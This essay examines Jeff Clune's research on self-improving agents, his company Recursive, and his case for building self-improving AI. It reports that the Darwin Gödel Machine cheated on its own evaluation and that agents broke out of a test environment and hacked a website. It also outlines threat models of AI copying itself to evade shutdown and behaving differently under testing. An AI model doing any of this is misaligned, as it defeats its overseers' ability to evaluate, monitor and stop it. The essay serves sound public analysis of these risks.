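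The 2024 version starts with working code supplied by a person, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposes variations on the experiment, scores each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and adds it to an archive of ideas. The system searches the scientific literature and drops ideas too close to existing work. For a chosen idea, it plans up to five experiments, changes the code, runs it and tries to repair any errors. It keeps notes on the results, then uses them to write a paper with graphs and citations. Its developers put the cost at less than $15 per paper.

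A second version, tested in 2025, no longer needs the starting code because it writes its own. It works in four stages: a rough trial, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see what each contributed. In each stage it tries many versions of the program in parallel, repairs some of the broken ones and extends the promising ones. A language model then picks the best version to start the next stage from. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

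In 2025 the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop on interesting negative results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the team's papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew all three papers as planned.

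Passing peer review was a milestone for a paper written entirely by AI, but the workshop's standard was not high. It accepted 70% of submissions, and only one of the AI's three papers was good enough. The main conference accepted 32%, and in its own review the team judged that none of the three met that standard. People also chose the most promising ideas, experiments and drafts, though they didn't edit the papers. Lu and colleagues argued that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, among others and at a higher total cost. That's true, but someone would still have had to find them. The experiment therefore shows how good the system's work could be after human selection, but it doesn't show how good a typical paper was.

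The Nature paper also lists common faults in the system's work, including naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that failed to carry out the main idea correctly, and inaccurate citations. These are more serious than clumsy writing, because a paper can look finished while its central experiment tests something other than the stated idea. They would be especially damaging in the system Clune described to Scarfe, since later papers would build on earlier results as if they were established. The published experiments assess papers one at a time, so they don't show whether an archive of AI-written papers would accumulate knowledge or mistakes.

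For a larger sample, Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer that combines five AI-written reviews into a decision. They checked it against ICLR's real decisions. For a human comparison, they used an earlier experiment at another conference, where two committees independently judged the same papers. Human reviewers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 66%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers that might have been in its training data and 66% on later ones.

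| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would have accepted | Accepted papers it would have rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The human committees and the automated reviewer had similar averages but opposite weaknesses. Each human committee rejected many papers that the other had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The comparison is approximate because the two groups of papers were different. Still, a lenient reviewer is a poor choice for deciding what enters an archive that later work will rely on.

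It may still be good enough to compare one group of AI-written papers with another. By its scores, papers improved as Lu and colleagues used newer language models and more computing power per paper. They took this as a sign that later versions would be much better. The Nature paper came out in March 2026, but its workshop experiment used models from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to what such a system could produce by the end of 2026.

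### An agent that rewrites its own code

ADAS searches for better agents, but the meta agent that designs them stays the same. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune wrote with Jenny Zhang, Hu, Lu and Robert Lange, describes a coding agent that modifies itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical machine proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for a complicated program, so, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

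The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. The agent edits a copy of its own code, perhaps by adding a better tool for viewing files. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and puts working versions into an archive. In each later round, it selects agents from the archive as parents, and each parent produces a modified version of itself. Weaker agents can also be selected, since one may turn out to be a stepping stone to a better agent.

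On SWE-bench, a test based on reported bugs in real software, the share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change, so the gains came from the code around it. The design relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at reprogramming itself. That is plausible because both require editing code, but redesigning an agent has no clear answer, unlike fixing a reported bug.

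Replacing proof with testing made self-modification practical, but it also reintroduced the problem described by Goodhart's law. The system sometimes cheated on its evaluation, as The Register reported in a 2025 article listed in Clune's *Press Coverage*.

The self-improvement was also incomplete, because an agent could rewrite its own code but not the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive, which the researchers had fixed. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on the clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with an ordinary score can therefore be a good parent if its descendants do well. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

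## Risk, regulation and the decision to build self-improving AI, 2024 to 2026

While Clune's lab was building agents that redesign themselves, he was also asking governments to prepare for AI that nobody could control. He and 24 co-authors published a warning in *Science* in May 2024, after releasing a first version the year before. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) said that society had to take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next.

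They thought that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Their account of how people could lose control begins with training. A reward rarely captures everything the developers want, so a system may learn to earn it without doing what they intended. Training data never covers every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goal when it meets a new one. If such a system were capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world so that nobody could shut it down. Control could also pass to AI without any plotting. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check its decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

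"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Clune co-wrote, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for laws whose requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risks acceptably low, as aircraft makers do. Outside auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would prepare to require licenses and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Until such laws existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments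 stating what they would do if tests revealed particular dangers.

Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. The ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without any change to its language model, so a regulator who had tested only the model would have missed the gain. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to focus most closely on models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and to spare low-risk academic research. That distinction is harder to maintain when a small academic team can add so much to a large model that a company has already trained.

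### Safety and governance in the 2025 interview

Clune discussed these subjects again with Tim Scarfe on Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025. According to the show notes, he said that open-ended agents could cause harm by accident and that malicious people could misuse them. The notes also list discussions of safety monitoring, the limits of alignment, open-source models and global governance, but they give his conclusions without his reasoning.

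Thought Cloning suggests that a person or another program could monitor an agent by reading its stated plans, and stop it before it acts. This works only if the stated plans match what drives the agent's behavior and the monitor reads them in time.

An incident in 2026 showed how hard it can be to detect an attack by AI agents in time to stop it. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, often explaining their reasoning. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same break-in went undiscovered for several days. The messages helped people understand the attack afterwards but did not prevent it.

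Open-source models raise a different difficulty, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, and users can remove their safeguards. The same is true of research software. In his lecture slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune reported that the team behind Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) had released all its code, prompts and generated agents. The team had run the agents in isolated containers, monitored them and seen no dangerous behavior, but anyone who downloads the code can run it without those precautions. Clune added that "more work is needed" on safety in ADAS and in all self-improving AI.

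According to the show notes, Clune favored coalitions of democracies, regulation of the most advanced models and global protocols for alignment. The Science paper also supported regulating the most advanced models. The other two proposals could conflict, because a coalition of democracies that wants to stay ahead of authoritarian states has a reason to move fast, while a global protocol needs those states to take part. The Science paper had several authors from Chinese universities and counted China among the key countries already discussing the risks. The notes don't explain how Clune would combine the two proposals.

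### From LawZero to Recursive

In 2025, Clune became a scientific adviser to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, and co-authored *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. His CV dates the LawZero role to 2025–2026 and the founding of his company, Recursive, to January 2026.

Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May 2026 with more than $650 million from investors, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The investors valued it at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees. GV, Google's venture capital arm, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. Clune's co-founders include Richard Socher, the chief executive and a former chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, a professor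 at University College London.

Recursive aims to build a commercial version of the AI-generating algorithm. On its homepage, the company repeats Clune's argument that learned methods replace hand-designed ones as data and computing power grow. It concludes that "the fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The founders plan to begin with AI that does AI research, then extend the method to every other science.

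In 2019 Clune conceded that a shortage of computing power favored the manual path. In July 2026 Recursive committed most of the money it had raised to computing power, signing a $410 million agreement to run its research on Amazon's cloud service over several years. Dina (2026) reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the company called this the smallest such deal it would sign.

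Amazon's (2026) announcement also describes Recursive's first public results. Its automated research system set records on three benchmarks and beat a leaderboard record representing two years of human work. One benchmark, NanoGPT Speedrun, is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The system can clearly do useful AI research, but people had already chosen the goal and score for each benchmark. An open-ended system would also have to decide what was worth trying.

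### A forecast for self-improving AI

Clune's *Press Coverage* page lists items on AI in science from CBC's Quirks & Quarks in 2025 and Newstalk in 2026. His newest forecast appeared in the German magazine Der Spiegel on 30 July 2026. He told the interviewer, Schlak, that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five, or by mid-2031. The article describes self-improving AI as a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which then builds a better one, and so on.

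These are the odds that the technology will arrive, not that it will do harm. They can't be compared directly with his 30% chance of AGI by 2030, because that forecast was about how much paid work AI could do, and an AI might do half of all paid work without being able to design its successor.

Clune compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade earlier, when the pictures were still poor but about to improve quickly. He thought solutions existed for every remaining obstacle and only needed refinement. As a co-founder of Recursive, he has a financial interest in that being true, although his estimate of a 10% chance in two years is modest.

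Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, was less optimistic. In June 2026, shortly before joining OpenAI, he told Schlak that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve. He thought checking the results was the greater obstacle. If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, the process may stop after one round.

Clune's earlier systems had this weakness. OMNI-EPIC's test for success and the AI Scientist's automated reviewer both made frequent mistakes. Clune and Yang disagree mainly about whether refinement alone can fix this.

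More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by the research organization METR. METR estimated that a year's improvement in the company's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. It attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the work, redacted the most useful evidence. Salvaggio questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. This matters for Clune's forecast because a company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI is still improving the AI itself, so it may reach Clune's milestone sooner but has not reached it yet.

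### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

After co-founding the company, Clune published an essay on his website, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, to explain why he was building something he considered dangerous. He wrote that he had thought about the question for more than a decade and had "literally lost sleep many nights" over it. He told readers who worry about self-improving AI, "I am one of you." He gave three reasons for doing the work: its benefits outweigh its risks, somebody will build it anyway, and open-ended algorithms can help make it safer.

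Clune argued that superintelligence could cure all diseases, and he wrote about parents losing children to leukemia and people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's. He also expected it to provide abundant resources without further damage to the planet, and nearly free personal education for everyone. He acknowledged that there would be "massive disruption" and that society would have to rethink how it shares resources.

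However, the essay gives no probability of catastrophe and no estimate of how much good would justify a given risk, so its conclusion that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks is hard to check. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone can yet make such a judgment well. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. That uncertainty also counts against confident predictions of disaster, but it isn't enough to justify starting the process.

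There is also a problem with the comparison. Clune weighs a world with superintelligence against today's world, with its diseases and poverty. Someone who wants to wait can agree with him about every benefit and still prefer to have them later and more safely. Suppose that building now carries a probability p of catastrophe and building later, after more safety research, carries a lower probability q. Let B be the value of success, L the loss from a catastrophe and D the cost of the delay. Building now has the higher expected value only if

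D > (p − q)(B + L)

For example, if waiting would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, not waiting would be better only if the delay would lose more than 5% of everything at stake (L). Delay would lead to deaths from diseases that an earlier superintelligence might have cured. But human extinction would end every later benefit, which makes L very large, so Clune's first reason works only if waiting would reduce the risk very little.

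### Is it inevitable?

His second reason could fill that gap. If somebody else will build self-improving AI just as soon without him, his restraint won't give the world more time for safety research. Clune wrote that he believes it is "inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", and that the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He doesn't argue for this belief.

Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that governments could act now and that the first step should be to prevent superintelligence from being created, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He pointed out that companies openly advertise superintelligence as their goal, so governments know whom to regulate. That advantage might not last if self-improvement came to need much less computing power.

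Some of the companies involved also think that governments could at least control the pace. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has reproduced a statement in which staff of the main Western AI companies, including several chief scientists, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories evidently think the speed of development can be changed, even if they expect the technology to arrive eventually.

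Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, objects that believing a rival will go ahead can itself cause the race. In an interview summarized in Shortform's *#1079*, he argues that leaders who think "if I don't build it, someone else will" give up caution and create the danger together. Conitzer uses game theory to analyze whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same choice.

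A simple example, which is not Conitzer's, shows how a company's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. If two companies both wait, each gets 4 points. If only one starts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both start, each gets 1. A company that trusts its rival to wait should wait too, but one that thinks its rival is more likely than not to start does better by starting. If each expects the other to start, both start and get 1 point instead of 4. A reliable way to check that the other side is waiting would solve this problem. If starting alone were worth 5 points, each company would start whatever it expected of the other, and only an enforceable agreement could stop them. Clune doesn't say in his essay which situation he thinks the world is in.

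Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that Clune should help build it. Inevitability is a good reason to work on safety, but he could also have done that at LawZero or at his university. To justify founding Recursive, he would have to show that the company's contribution to safety outweighs the danger it adds by speeding up the race. In its favor, researchers who build the most advanced systems can test safety methods on them and may have more influence over industry standards and government policy. Against it, Recursive has brought hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of leading researchers into the competition, and it advertises its approach as the fastest. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticizes a much larger company, but its objection to racing would apply to Recursive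 too.

Refusing to take part can also have an effect. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety fears drew enormous attention, and according to Thompson, dozens of politicians around the world called for new rules. Clune wrote that he respects people who don't want to work on the technology but feels "compelled to try" to make it go well. That explains his choice, but not whether one more company makes the race more dangerous.

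### Using open-ended search for safety

As his third and most concrete reason, Clune argued that the kind of search used to invent new tasks and agents can also find a model's flaws. He cited three projects by himself and others at Recursive.

- **Rainbow Teaming** searches for many different prompts that make a language model misbehave and keeps the most effective of each kind. It is a quality-diversity algorithm applied to attacks.
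- **Automated Capability Discovery** has a model invent tasks to reveal surprising abilities and failures, including ones that human testers might not think to look for.
- **Foundation Model Self-Play** has language models invent strategies for competing against each other, so that each success gives the other side a new problem to solve.

Finding several different ways to break a model is useful because a developer who knows only one may fix that one and leave the rest. Clune hopes such methods will help developers find weaknesses and then patch them automatically.

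Searching a model for dangerous abilities can't establish that it is safe. According to the Science paper, failing to find such an ability doesn't prove that it is absent, and advanced systems might behave differently when people are testing them. Automatic patching is also risky, since training a model against a particular search may teach it to pass that search without fixing the underlying fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already cheated on its own evaluation. A self-improving system would also need new tests after every important change, and the testing would have to keep up with the improvement.

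The projects therefore support Clune's claim that open-ended methods can contribute to safety, but they are weaker support for building self-improving AI. He published two of them in 2025, before Recursive existed, and all three can be used on other companies' models. A better argument would be that future self-improving systems will have new kinds of faults, which researchers can study only with access to those systems. That argument would favor building them slowly enough to study each version before making the next.

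### Recursive's safety commitments

On its homepage, Recursive promises, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety," and says that the system must help humanity flourish. The homepage doesn't name any ability of the system that would lead the company to stop, or describe a role for outside auditors. In the essay, Clune promised that Recursive would put safety and alignment first and "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology became more powerful.

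These promises are much less specific than the if-then commitments that he and his co-authors had asked major AI companies to publish, with detailed measures and independent scrutiny. Neither the homepage nor the essay specifies how much the company will spend on safety. The Science paper's standard for major technology companies was at least a third of the research budget.
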